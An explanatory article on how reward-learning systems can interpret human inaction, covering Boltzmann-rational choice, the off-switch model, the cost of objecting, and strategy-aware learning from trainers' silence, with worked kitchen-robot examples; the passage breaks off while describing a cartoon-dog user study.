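# Modelling inaction and the cost of objecting in human feedback

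## Feedback as a choice, and why doing nothing is ambiguous

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers what a person wants from what the person does. For a long time the evidence was mostly deliberate, such as demonstrating a task or picking the better of two outcomes. Researchers have since extended it to behaviour that people may not intend as a message, such as pushing a robot's arm aside or switching the machine off. If switching a machine off is evidence of what someone wants, then so is leaving it on, which is what people do most of the time. Inaction here means that the person does not respond to the system's behaviour with a correction, complaint, takeover, shutdown or anything else.

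Suppose a home robot rearranges a person's kitchen each night after she goes to bed. It moves the mugs to the shelf above the kettle, alphabetizes the spices and puts the big pan in the bottom drawer. In the morning she makes coffee and says nothing. An objection is any act that expresses disapproval or stops the behaviour, from muttering "put those back" to unplugging the robot. By the tenth morning, she still hasn't objected.

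She may well like the new kitchen. There are other explanations:

- She is content. The mugs are better where they are now.
- She is indifferent, and would not cross the room for either arrangement.
- She dislikes it, but explaining where everything belongs would take ten minutes, and moving one mug back herself takes five seconds.
- She has not noticed. The pan has been in the wrong drawer all week and she has not cooked.
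- She does not know that she can object, or how.
- She expects no effect, perhaps because she complained about the spices once and found them in alphabetical order again the next day.
- She has a habit of speaking up only to praise, in which case her saying nothing is a bad sign.

Several of these reasons came up when Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 chatbot users for *Feedback by Design* about what they do when an answer disappoints them. Some accepted a poor answer and repaired it themselves because that was faster. Some did not check the output closely enough to find the fault. One had corrected a chatbot, received an apology and then got the same answer again. Of the five participants with little experience of complex tasks, one said of giving feedback, "I didn't know it was possible", and three others said much the same. Sixteen interviews can show that these reasons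 exist, but not how common each one is.

Inaction is common. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to search 148,715 multi-turn conversations with ChatGPT for any sign that the user was satisfied or dissatisfied, and found such signs in about 12.8 per cent of them. The figure is rough, because GPT-4's labels for dissatisfaction agreed only moderately with those of human annotators. Still, a system that learned only from expressed reactions would have nothing to learn from in roughly seven out of eight conversations.

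Sharma and colleagues also point to a tradition in social and organisational psychology that treats giving feedback as a trade-off, in which people give feedback when they expect the benefit to outweigh the thought, time and social awkwardness involved. Two quantities describe this trade-off. The gain from objecting, D, is how much better the outcome is for the person if she objects than if she does nothing, before subtracting the cost of objecting, c, which is measured in the same units. D is positive when she dislikes what the assistant did, negative when she is content, and near zero when she is indifferent. If effort stops her from objecting, D is positive but smaller than c. If she expects an objection to have no effect, D may be large even though she believes it is small. The remaining reasons for doing nothing fit less well. Someone who has not noticed the change, or does not know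 she can object, is not weighing anything, and someone with a habit of only praising is following a rule about when to speak.

### Working back from behaviour to wants

The assistant is trying to learn a reward function, a numerical description of what the person wants. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, define it as a function that assigns a number to every trajectory, or complete course of behaviour the robot could follow. In the kitchen, a trajectory is one evening's work. A simple reward function might add points for each item within easy reach and subtract points for each item no longer in its usual place. Someone who cooks from habit would weigh the two differently from someone who is always searching for ingredients. The person never writes these numbers down and probably could not, so the assistant has to infer them from her behaviour.

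The standard way to do that is Bayesian updating. The assistant starts with a prior, the probability it gives each candidate reward function before seeing any behaviour. For each candidate, it then calculates how probable the person's behaviour would be if that candidate were true. It multiplies the two numbers and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The probability rises for candidates under which the behaviour was expected and falls for the others.

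With only two hypotheses, "she likes the new arrangement" and "she dislikes it", the effect of an observation depends only on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose people who like the arrangement say nothing on 95 per cent of mornings, and people who dislike it say nothing on 50 per cent. One morning's inaction then has a likelihood ratio of 95/50, or 1.9 in favour of liking, and an assistant that started at even odds should raise its probability that she likes it to about 66 per cent. If people who dislike the arrangement say nothing on 90 per cent of mornings, because complaining is a nuisance, the ratio falls to about 1.06, close to the value of 1 at which inaction provides no evidence, and the probability rises only to about 51 per cent.

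Repeated observations do not necessarily resolve the ambiguity. Jeon and colleagues combine observations by multiplying their likelihoods, which assumes that the observations are independent given the reward function. Under that assumption, ten mornings of inaction, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.9, give a combined ratio of more than 600, which is near certainty. But suppose the 50 per cent arises because half the people who dislike the arrangement complain on the first morning, and the other half never do because they do not know they can. Among people who dislike the arrangement, ten mornings of inaction are then as likely as one, so the likelihood ratio can never exceed 2, however long the assistant waits.

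### The Boltzmann-rational model

Percentages like these have to come from somewhere, and the assistant needs a theory of how people choose in order to supply them. The usual one is the Boltzmann-rational model, which Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, describes as the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems on numerical rewards. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a constant:

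P(x) = exp(β · r(x)) / Σ exp(β · r(y))

Here x is the option she chooses, r(x) is the reward of the outcome it leads to, and the sum in the denominator is over every option y she had, including x. She is more likely to choose better options but sometimes makes mistakes, and the constant β, called the rationality coefficient, determines how often. Suppose she is choosing where the mugs should go, and the shelf above the kettle is worth one unit more to her than the shelf by the sink. With β at 0, she picks at random, so she chooses the kettle shelf half the time. With β at 1, she chooses it 73 per cent of the time, and with β at 5, more than 99 per cent.

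β has no meaning apart from the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves every choice probability as it was, so, as Pitis points out, observed choices reveal only the product of the two. The same goes for a cost of objecting measured in units of reward: a cost of "3" is large or small only in relation to β.

Jeon and colleagues derive this formula from a modest assumption about people. Herbert Simon proposed that people satisfice, settling for whatever is good enough instead of always taking the option with the highest reward. In numerical terms, a person's choices fall short of the best available option by some average amount, ε. Many patterns of choice have the same average shortfall. For example, she might almost always take the best option and very occasionally a terrible one, or she might often take the second best. Jeon and colleagues use the pattern with the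 greatest entropy, a measure of how evenly a probability distribution spreads over its options, because it assumes the least about her beyond the shortfall.

The rest is a short piece of calculus. The quantity to maximise is the entropy, −Σ p(x) log p(x), under two constraints: the probabilities sum to one, and the average reward equals the highest reward minus ε. Attach a multiplier λ to the first constraint and β to the second, set the derivative for each option to zero, and the result is

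−log p(x) − 1 + λ + β · r(x) = 0

So log p(x) equals β · r(x) plus a constant, and p(x) is proportional to exp(β · r(x)), which is the Boltzmann formula. β is the value that makes the average shortfall equal ε. As the shortfall goes to zero, β goes to infinity. β is zero when the shortfall is the same as it would be from picking randomly, and negative when the person does worse than that by favouring bad options.

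The entropy argument adds nothing in the simplest model of inaction, where a person has only two options, to object or do nothing. If the options differ in value, the average shortfall already fixes both probabilities. Pitis offers a different justification with a similar limitation, requiring that the relative probability of two options depend only on the difference in their value, whatever else is on offer. With three options, this forces the exponential form, because going from the first to the third by way of the second adds the differences and multiplies the ratios, and among functions that favour the better option, only exponentials turn sums into products. With two options there is no such chain, so any curve that rises with the difference in value meets the requirement.

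In the two-option case, the model adds the strong assumption that β stays the same when the stakes change. Suppose someone picks the worse of two options one time in ten when the difference is one unit, which corresponds to a β of about 2.2. If the difference grows to ten units, she errs about once in 3.5 billion choices if β stays fixed, but once in a hundred if her average shortfall stays fixed. An assistant built on fixed β would therefore treat a single morning of inaction as almost conclusive evidence that she does not mind very much. That confidence would rest on the shape of a curve that neither derivation establishes for two options.

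### Two ways of misreading inaction

Leaving out the cost of objecting causes the more dangerous misreading. Someone who chooses almost perfectly objects when D is greater than c and otherwise does nothing. A model with no cost term predicts that she will object whenever D is greater than zero. People whose D lies between zero and c dislike what the assistant did but say nothing because objecting isn't worth the cost, and the model wrongly classifies them as approving.

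Jeon and colleagues model the off switch as a choice between switching the robot off and doing nothing, and they treat doing nothing as a preference for the course the robot was already on. Reward depends only on what the robot does, so the comparison leaves out the effort of getting up and reaching the switch. They say in an appendix footnote that they could easily extend the formalism to a person who trades reward off against her own effort, but their model of the off switch does not include that extension.

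β does not capture a cost of objecting, even though it is there to absorb human imperfection. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that the standard practice is to treat β as a fixed measure of overall noise, on the assumption that people depart from their real preferences uniformly and at random. A cost of objecting instead pushes everyone towards inaction. In a model without a cost term, a person who dislikes the new kitchen objects on at least half of all mornings at any β from zero upwards, so no such β makes weeks of silence look like the behaviour of a person who minds. Lowering β weakens the inference that she approves, and at zero the inference disappears, but then her objections carry no information either.

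The opposite error is to read missing praise as disapproval. Suppose she says "oh, that's nice" about the mugs on the first morning and never mentions them again. An assistant that expects thanks for good work would conclude that she no longer likes the idea, when more likely she has got used to it. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes this pattern as a training strategy called diminishing returns, in which the trainer saves effort by praising a good action less and less as the learner adopts it.

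Records of chatbot use suggest that praise is too rare to rely on as a sign of satisfaction. In the data of Shi and colleagues, 13,582 conversations contained a sign of dissatisfaction and only 5,447 a sign of satisfaction. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations turn by turn and also found that positive feedback was rare. In longer conversations, however, more than half of the users' later messages contained some kind of feedback, much of it negative, so people do object readily in some settings. One plausible reason is that adding a complaint takes little effort when a person is already typing a reply. Another is that some of these conversations became long because the early answers were bad. Where objecting takes so little effort, the absence of an objection deserves more weight than it does in the kitchen.

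Scoring inaction as neutral does not avoid both errors, because it still ranks behaviour that draws no comment below behaviour that draws praise. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, describes a method from 2011 that counts the trainer's approval as a reward of +0.5, disapproval as −0.5, and no response as 0. Under this scheme, putting the mugs above the kettle would earn 0.5 on the first morning and 0 on every morning after, so the assistant would have reason to try putting them somewhere else.

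## What the Boltzmann model infers from inaction, with and without a cost

Giving inaction a fixed score, even 0, means deciding in advance what inaction means. Reward-rational choice, the framework that Jeon and colleagues propose, instead models every kind of feedback as an approximately rational choice from a set of options, which can include doing nothing. What a person did, even if it was nothing, is therefore evidence only in comparison with what else she could have done.

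### Choice set, grounding and likelihood

To model a kind of feedback in this way, a researcher starts with the choice set, the options the person was choosing among. Sometimes the person can see these options, as when a robot shows her two ways of laying the table and asks which is better. More often the researcher has to guess them. For a demonstration, for example, the researcher assumes that the person chose from all the ways she could have done the task. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that if the guess is wrong, the robot may learn a worse reward function.

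The model also needs a grounding, a rule that maps each option to the robot behaviour it would lead to, because a reward function scores trajectories, not sentences or button presses. The grounding might map the instruction "Do not go over the water" to all the trajectories that stay off the water, each equally likely.

The Boltzmann formula then gives the likelihood. An option's value in the formula is the reward of the trajectory it leads to, or the average reward if it could lead to several.

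A robot that stands still obeys the water instruction perfectly. But the choice set also includes telling the robot to stand still. Because she didn't say that, a robot using the model infers that she probably wants it to go somewhere.

### The off switch as a choice between two trajectories

In the two-option model of the off switch, doing nothing leads to the trajectory the robot had planned, and switching it off leads to the trajectory so far, followed by standing in the same spot until time runs out. Jeon and colleagues take the idea from the off-switch game, a one-step model of whether a person lets a robot act, and extend it to plans with many steps. The gain from objecting, D, is then the reward of the halted trajectory minus the reward of the planned one, and the Boltzmann formula simplifies to

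P(object) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · D))

The probability that she does nothing is one minus the probability that she objects. When D is zero, she objects half the time. When D is negative, she usually does nothing, so each time she does nothing, the robot shifts its belief towards reward functions that rank its plan above stopping.

The inference from a person's inaction is narrower than "she approves". Suppose a woman comes downstairs at 2 a.m. and finds that her robot has spread the spice jars over the counter and is halfway through putting them in alphabetical order. She dislikes alphabetical order, but if she stops the robot now, there will be thirty jars on the counter at breakfast, so she goes back to bed. Her inaction is evidence that she prefers a finished spice rack to a half-finished one, but not that she wanted the robot to start.

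*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this limit, using the same two options and also leaving out effort. The proof assumes that reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the colour of the floor the robot is crossing. A stop then gives information only about features that appear in the trajectory the person stopped, whereas a comparison can involve any two trajectories. In the paper's small gridworld example, unlimited stops leave a wider range of reward functions possible than unlimited feedback of any other type studied. The analysis concerns stops, but the limit also applies to inaction, which is the other answer to the same question. However many mornings she leaves the mugs above the kettle, the robot cannot learn from this whether she would prefer them on hooks.

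The grounding also assumes that she knows what the robot is going to do. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, explicitly assume that the person can see the planned trajectory before deciding whether to stop it. This assumption fails when the person is asleep upstairs.

Their choice set is also different. The person picks when the robot should stop, and letting it finish is the last option, so a 25-step plan gives 26 options. Someone who does not care what the robot does would let it finish one time in 26, compared with one time in two under the two-option model. Suppose another person badly wants the plan finished and almost never stops it. When she does nothing, her inaction supports "she wants this" over "she does not care" by about 2 to 1 under the two-option model and about 26 to 1 under the 26-option model. Her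 behaviour is the same in both cases, so the extra confidence comes entirely from how finely the researcher divided up time.

A robot may also assume a choice set containing options the person never had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a robot that wrongly assumes a shopper buying peanuts saw both an expensive pack in flashy packaging and a cheap, dull one with more peanuts. The paper finds that some such errors do much more harm than others. In the most extreme case, the robot takes the feedback to be the worst possible for the true reward function and updates strongly towards the opposite of that function. A person who does not know that she can object has only one option, so she does nothing with probability 1 whatever she wants. The robot should learn nothing from her inaction, but a robot that assumes she could have objected will interpret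 it as approval.

### Subtracting the cost

Jeon and colleagues left effort as a possible extension. For the off switch, it takes one subtraction. If objecting costs her c, the value of objecting is the reward of the halted trajectory minus c, while the value of doing nothing is unchanged. The formula becomes

P(object) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (D − c)))

She now objects half the time when D equals c, where previously she did so when D was zero.

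As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose β is 2. Each morning the person either objects, and the old kitchen arrangement comes back, or does nothing, and the new one stays. The assistant is deciding whether she dislikes the new arrangement (D = +1) or likes it (D = −1).

| Cost of objecting (c) | Objects if she dislikes it | Objects if she likes it | Inaction favours "likes" by | An objection favours "dislikes" by |
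|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 7.4 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.8% | 1.96 to 1 | 28 to 1 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.25% | 1.13 to 1 | 48 to 1 |
| 3 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 1.02 to 1 | 54 to 1 |

When objecting is free, inaction and objection are equally strong evidence in opposite directions. At a cost of 2, inaction is very weak evidence, because someone who dislikes the kitchen arrangement does nothing on 88 per cent of mornings and someone who likes it does nothing on more than 99 per cent. An objection becomes far stronger evidence, because people who like the arrangement occasionally object by mistake when objecting is free but hardly ever do so at a cost of 2. At that cost, it would take about 31 mornings of inaction to cancel out one objection.

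As c grows, the ratio for an objection approaches an upper limit of exp(β · 2), about 55 here, where 2 is the difference between the two values of D. The evidence from inaction shrinks towards nothing. Objections also become rarer, so even an assistant that knows the cost learns more slowly when the cost is high.

### Growing surer of the wrong answer

Now suppose that objecting costs her 2 and she dislikes the kitchen, but the assistant assumes that objecting is free. Its error compounds with each observation. The natural unit for tracking this is the nat, which measures the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Likelihood ratios multiply from one observation to the next, so nats add. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

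Under the assumption that objecting is free, each morning of inaction adds 2 nats in favour of "likes" and each objection takes 2 away. She does nothing on 88.1 per cent of mornings and objects on 11.9 per cent, so the average change is

0.881 × 2 − 0.119 × 2 = 1.52 nats

in favour of the false hypothesis. The odds on it grow by a factor of about 4.6 every morning. Had objecting really been free, the assistant would have moved towards the truth at exactly the same rate.

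She might do nothing on nine mornings out of ten and object on the other. Starting from even odds, the assistant that ignores the cost ends up at 16 nats, or almost 9 million to 1, in favour of "she likes it". The assistant that knows the cost ends up at about 16 to 1 in favour of "she dislikes it". Even if she dislikes it, there is a 28 per cent chance that she never objects in ten mornings, and the second assistant would then favour "she likes it" by about 3.5 to 1. A single objection on the eleventh morning would reverse this, while the first assistant would need more than ten objections in a row.

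These results don't depend on the cost being 2. Suppose the hypotheses are that she dislikes the arrangement by D or likes it by the same amount. An assistant that assumes objecting is free adds βD nats to the log odds that she likes it for each morning of inaction, and subtracts βD for each objection. It therefore becomes more confident that she likes the arrangement if she objects on fewer than half the mornings. If she dislikes it, she objects that rarely whenever D, her gain from objecting, is less than the cost c, so more data makes the assistant more confident in the wrong answer.

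If the alternative to "dislikes" is "does not care", the inference goes wrong at a lower c. With β at 2 and D at 1, the assistant starts to drift towards "does not care" once c passes about 0.54. At that point she still objects on more than seven mornings in ten, but a fully rational person with no cost of objecting would object even more often, so the assistant concludes that she minds less than she does.

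If the assistant can consider every possible value of D, it settles on D − c, the value that best matches how often she objects. With a gain of 1 and a cost of 2, it concludes that D is −1, meaning that she likes the new kitchen as much as she in fact dislikes it. Leaving out the cost does limited harm if c is the same for everything the assistant does. Subtracting c from every D then leaves the order unchanged, so the assistant can still work out which of two arrangements bothers her more, though it can misjudge whether an arrangement is acceptable at all. If the cost varies, the order goes wrong too, and whatever the assistant does when she is too busy to complain will look better than what it does on a quiet Sunday.

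The drift is gradual because β is finite. Some methods take β to infinity, as Larian and colleagues do for an idealised expert teacher, so that each piece of feedback becomes a strict rule about which trajectory is better. If inaction were treated this way, putting up with the kitchen for a single morning would rule out every reward function under which she prefers the old one, and no later objection could restore them. If the model includes the cost of objecting, the strict rule is only that D is no greater than c.

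### Why lowering β is not a repair

Someone designing the assistant might accept all this and still leave c out, arguing that because people are imperfect, it is better to assume a lower β and trust their behaviour less. Ghosal and colleagues provide the best support for this advice.

The experiments on the effect of β used 10-by-10 gridworlds with tiles of four colours, where the unknown reward function gives a value to each colour. Simulated people with a known β provided demonstrations, comparisons or stops. One learner assumed that β was 1. Another first estimated β from the simulated person's feedback on four reward functions that the learner already knew. A third was given the true value. All three then tried to infer a new reward function from five pieces of feedback. When the feedback was very noisy, the learner that assumed 1 did much worse than the one that had estimated β, which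 did about as well as the one given the true value. When the simulated person was more rational than a β of 1 implies, assuming 1 did little harm.

Overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. If the person always picks the best option, the true reward function is among the best explanations of her behaviour at any β from zero up, so assuming too low a value only makes the learner less confident. If she picks a worse option, the probability that the model gives her choice under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. A learner that assumes a high β therefore treats her mistakes as strong evidence against what she actually wants. However, results in an appendix show that when β was too low, the learner estimated the individual tile values less accurately, even though the resulting behaviour was about as good.

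Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases, which is closer to the problem of inaction because a cost pushes everyone the same way. Some simulated people were short-sighted and undervalued later rewards, while others attended only to the most intense moments. Estimating β helped with demonstrations from both groups. When they combined the two biases, regret, a score where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than acting at random, fell from 0.37 with the default β to 0.11 with the estimated one. A learner with an exact model of the biases scored 0.05. But estimating β did not help with people who overestimated their chance of good outcomes. With stops, the feedback closest to the kitchen problem, the improvement for short-sighted people was slight and not significant.

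Ghosal and colleagues ran a small study with real people, in which seven participants each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The demonstrations were deliberately hard, because the marker moved six steps a second and kept sliding if the participant did not press a key. Estimating β improved learning from the demonstrations (p = 0.02) and helped most when the learner could choose which type of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly (p = 0.34). No participant had the chance to stop something or let it run, so the study supports estimating β for clumsy demonstrations but did not test inaction. Ghosal and colleagues leave the time and mental effort of giving feedback to future work.

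Their argument about mistakes does apply to someone deterred by a cost. In a model without c, her inaction looks like a bad choice, and a high β makes it strong evidence against the truth. A low β is safer, but only for the first few mornings. Someone who is merely noisy still makes the better choice more often than not, so a learner with too low a β still reaches the truth eventually. But someone deterred by a cost makes the choice that looks worse most of the time, so a low β only delays the wrong conclusion.

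In the kitchen example, the assistant should treat a morning of inaction as evidence of 1.13 to 1. A model without the cost c can match that figure if β is lowered from 2 to about 0.12. But without c, an objection is always exactly as strong as inaction, so it also falls to 1.13 to 1, when it should count for 48 to 1. The assistant also still drifts the wrong way, at about 0.09 nats a morning instead of 1.52, so it takes 16 times as long to become just as wrong.

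Estimating β from her behaviour does not fix the model either. Her true β is 2 and she finds complaining a nuisance, but the model's estimate depends on which arrangements the assistant sees her respond to. If the assistant watched her only with arrangements it knew she disliked, it would see her object 12 per cent of the time and estimate β at −2, as though she preferred bad outcomes. With only arrangements she liked, it would estimate β at 6, and with an even mixture of the two, about 0.23.

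Changing β from one observation to the next is a better idea, at least for one of the reasons people do nothing.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) reports a user study in which a robot explained which features of the task it was unsure about, and people then gave demonstrations with those features in mind. Learning improved when the robot combined these explanations with a rationality weighting set separately for each demonstration. According to the paper, this weighting assumes that people attended to the named features, which is justified only when the robot has directed their attention there. The same reasoning applies to inaction. On a morning when she never went into the kitchen, β should be close to zero. No information is lost, because she could not have objected to something she had not seen.

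A different model of stopping keeps the two kinds of evidence apart more successfully. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, assume that a supervisor's annoyance builds up. At each step, they calculate how much worse the robot's action was than the best one available, add this to the shortfalls from earlier steps with the older ones discounted, and call the total S. The chance that the supervisor stops the robot at that step, if she has not already done so, is

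1 − exp(−λ · S)

where a larger λ means a less forgiving supervisor. She stops the robot because of what it has done, whereas in the model of Jeon and colleagues she stops it because of what it is about to do. If no stop occurs, the learner treats the observation as right-censored, a term from survival analysis meaning that the record ended before the event did. All it learns is that she had not stopped the robot yet.

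This model has no cost of stopping, but a low λ can similarly weaken the evidence from inaction. Suppose the shortfall in a single step is 1 if the supervisor dislikes what the robot did and 0 if she likes it. With λ at about 0.13, she stops the robot 12 per cent of the time if she dislikes what it did, and inaction favours "likes" by only 1.14 to 1, much as in the kitchen example at a cost of 2. The model still treats stops as strong evidence, and in fact too strong. It assumes that a supervisor who sees no fault never stops the robot, so one accidental press of the button rules out every reward function under which the robot was behaving perfectly. λ also does not distinguish a patient supervisor from one who is sitting a long way from the switch.

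### When there are several ways to object

A person can usually object to a kitchen robot's behavior in more than one way. She could explain where everything belongs, move a mug while the robot watches, or unplug the robot. Jeon and colleagues call choosing among these the meta-choice and point out that it is itself informative. If she unplugged the robot when she could have corrected it, the robot can infer that stopping was better than any correction she might have made.

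The model has two stages. The person first picks a type of feedback, with probability proportional to exp(β₀ · V), where V is the reward she can expect from using that type and β₀ measures how reliably she picks the best one. She then makes a choice within that type, following the usual Boltzmann formula. The robot infers her reward function from both choices.

The experiment used a gridworld containing a goal and a patch of lava, where a simulated person could either correct the robot's path or switch it off. In one layout, every correction went through the lava, so switching off was best. A robot that considered the person's choice of feedback type (the meta-choice) became more confident that lava was bad than one that considered only the feedback itself. In the other layout, a correction was best, and the robot inferred from the person's decision not to switch it off that reaching the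 goal mattered to her. As a result, regret in new layouts was lower, and the advantage grew with β₀. The simulated person followed the same formula the robot used to interpret her, so the experiment shows how much information there would be if people chose this way, but not that they do.

In a further experiment, Jeon and colleagues varied both the person's true β₀ and the value the robot assumed, and averaged the results over 50 reward functions. When the person picked types at random but the robot assumed that she picked carefully, its beliefs ended up far from what they should have been and its regret was high. When she picked with at least moderate care, getting β₀ wrong distorted its beliefs much less. They conclude that a robot should drop the assumption if it finds that someone is poor at picking the best type.

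But people may also choose carefully and take effort into account. Jeon and colleagues, who leave effort out of their model, think a term for it would be especially interesting in this case, because some types of feedback are much harder to give than others. In another invented example, explaining the right arrangement would gain her 3 units and cost her 2.5, pulling the plug would gain her 1 and cost 0.5, and doing nothing would gain and cost nothing. Each is a single option, and β₀ is 2.

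| What she does | Probability if the model ignores effort | Probability if the model includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Explains | 98% | 42% |
| Pulls the plug | 1.8% | 42% |
| Does nothing | 0.2% | 16% |

A robot that ignores effort would consider it very unlikely that someone who wanted a different arrangement would unplug it. If she did, the obvious explanation would be that she does not want the kitchen rearranged at all. If she did nothing, the robot would treat this as even stronger evidence that she was happy, because its model predicts that someone with her preferences would do nothing only about once in 400 times. The real figure is nearly one in six. Taking the meta-choice into account lets the robot infer more from each thing she does or leaves undone, which also increases the error when the model leaves out the cost of each option to her.

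### Things people have left alone

A robot can draw the same kind of inference from the state of objects. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) considers a robot that enters a room where Alice has been living. An unbroken vase stands in the middle of the room. Alice could easily have knocked it over while crossing the room, so the robot infers that she cares about keeping it intact and walks around it, even though nobody told it to. The algorithm simulates what Alice might have done under different reward functions and looks for the one that best explains the present state of the room.

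The inference depends on what opportunities Alice had to act. When the vase stood far from any route she would have taken, the algorithm learned almost nothing from its being intact, and the robot broke it. The inference also requires an assumption about how long Alice has been there. When the assumed time was too long, the algorithm still learned what to avoid, since an unbroken vase is stronger evidence of care if she has had more chances to break it, but it did worse at learning what she wanted done. Two apples in a basket suggest an interest in apples if she has had a few minutes to pick them, but very little interest if the assumed time is 100 steps and she picked only two.

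This model also leaves out effort. Reward depends only on the state of the room, so the only penalty for changing something is the time it takes. The model could easily lead us to infer that Alice wants an ugly vase exactly where it is, when she has been meaning to move it for years.

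## When inaction is a trainer's habit

The models so far explain inaction by what the person stood to gain or lose by acting, but some inaction is closer to a habit. Many dog trainers give a treat when the dog gets something right and do nothing when it gets something wrong, so no response from them usually means the dog made a mistake. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) built two learning algorithms around this observation in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*. The algorithms were among the first to give "no feedback" a meaning that depends on the trainer.

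In *Learning Something from Nothing*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues study an agent that sees a situation and takes one action, which the trainer then praises, punishes (a form of objection) or doesn't respond to. Each situation has one right action. They point out that if no response scores 0, it is unclear what the agent should do next. It could keep the action, since 0 is better than a punishment, or change it, since another might earn praise.

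### Two rates of doing nothing

The first algorithm, Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL), assumes that the trainer responds in two steps. She judges whether the action was right, and makes a mistake with probability e. If she thinks it was right, she does nothing with probability μ₊ and otherwise praises it. If she thinks it was wrong, she does nothing with probability μ₋ and otherwise punishes it. The likelihoods of inaction are therefore

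P(nothing | right action) = (1 − e) · μ₊ + e · μ₋

P(nothing | wrong action) = e · μ₊ + (1 − e) · μ₋

The two rates, μ₊ and μ₋, describe the trainer's habit. In a longer account of the same work, *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) simulate trainers with e at 0.05 and each rate at either 0.1 or 0.9. The formulas give the following results for those values, including a fourth habit that the simulation left out.

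| Trainer's habit | μ₊ | μ₋ | Does nothing if right | Does nothing if wrong | Inaction favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly only punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 86% | 14% | "right" by 6.1 to 1 |
| Mostly only praises | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14% | 86% | "wrong" by 6.1 to 1 |
| Responds to nearly everything | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | neither |
| Rarely responds | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% | 90% | neither |

How often a trainer does nothing therefore matters less than whether she does so more often after right actions or wrong ones. One of the last two trainers gives far more feedback than the other, but inaction from either is no evidence of whether an action was right.

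The strength of evidence from praise or punishment doesn't depend on the trainer's habit in this way, because the probability that she speaks up at all appears in both likelihoods and cancels. At an error rate of 0.05, praise favours "right", and punishment "wrong", by 19 to 1.

SABL starts by treating every action as equally likely to be right in each situation. It makes a Bayesian update after each response, or lack of one, and takes the most probable action the next time the situation comes up. If a trainer who mostly gives only praise does nothing when the agent goes up, "up" becomes less probable and the other directions become more probable.

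### Working out the habit

SABL needs μ₊ and μ₋ in advance, but a learner will rarely have them. The second algorithm, Inferring SABL (I-SABL), estimates them during training. The problem is circular, because the learner needs the right actions to count how often the trainer did nothing after right and wrong ones, and it needs those rates to infer the right actions from her inaction.

Expectation maximisation is a standard method for problems like this. It guesses one unknown, uses the guess to estimate the other, and goes back and forth until nothing changes. In I-SABL, the steps are:

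1. Guess at random which action is right in each situation.
2. Consider every possible pair of μ₊ and μ₋, all equally likely to begin with. Weight each pair by how well it would explain the whole record of feedback if the guess were correct.
3. Average over the weighted pairs to find how much one instance of inaction counts for or against an action, as a log likelihood ratio. Call this w.
4. In each situation, give every action a score of ln((1 − e)/e) × (praises − punishments) + w × (times the trainer did nothing), and choose the action with the highest score.
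5. Return to step 2 with the new choices, and stop when they stay the same.

When e is 0.05, each praise adds about 2.9 to an action's score and each punishment subtracts the same amount. For a trainer who clearly belongs in the "mostly only praises" row of the table, w is about −1.8, so her inaction counts as a little over 60 per cent of a punishment.

I-SABL cannot start learning from inaction alone. Suppose the agent goes left ten times in the same situation and the trainer never responds. Left may be correct and the trainer seldom praises, or it may be wrong and she seldom punishes. I-SABL starts with no preference between these habits, so both explanations fit equally well, and whether it keeps "left" depends on its random first guess.

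Explicit feedback can show whether a trainer's inaction means that an action was right or wrong. Suppose the trainer has praised the agent several times for going left in one situation and has done nothing when it went up or right there. She evidently tends to do nothing when the action is wrong, and I-SABL can apply that to situations in which she has never given feedback. This works only if she has the same habit in every situation.

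Loftin and colleagues tested both algorithms with simulated trainers who taught an agent to reach a goal on a 15-by-15 grid, sometimes while avoiding obstacles. The learner had 192 possible policies to choose from. Loftin and colleagues report how many steps it took, on average, to identify the right one:

| Trainer's habit | I-SABL | SABL, assuming equal rates | SABL, assuming she mostly only praises | SABL, assuming she mostly only punishes |
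|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to nearly everything | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Mostly only praises | 69 | 153 | 65 | failed in most runs |
| Mostly only punishes | 76 | 191 | failed in most runs | 51 |

A learner that assumes equal rates ignores inaction, so it learned slowly from trainers who used only one kind of feedback. Assuming the opposite habit was far worse, because the learner then treated every unpunished mistake as correct, or every unpraised correct action as a mistake. I-SABL did nearly as well as a learner that knew the trainer's habit when the trainer mostly praised, and somewhat less well when she mostly punished. With the mostly punishing trainer, I-SABL needed explicit feedback only about 15 times, compared with 37 for the learner that ignored inaction. However, these trainers followed the learner's own formula, so the figures show what is possible when the model is right.

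### People training a cartoon dog

In the studies with people, the agent was a cartoon dog guarding a cornfield. Every two seconds, a rat appeared at one of 12 points around the edge, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The trainer could use the keyboard to reward or punish the dog, or do nothing. She ended the session when she thought the dog had learned the task or never would.

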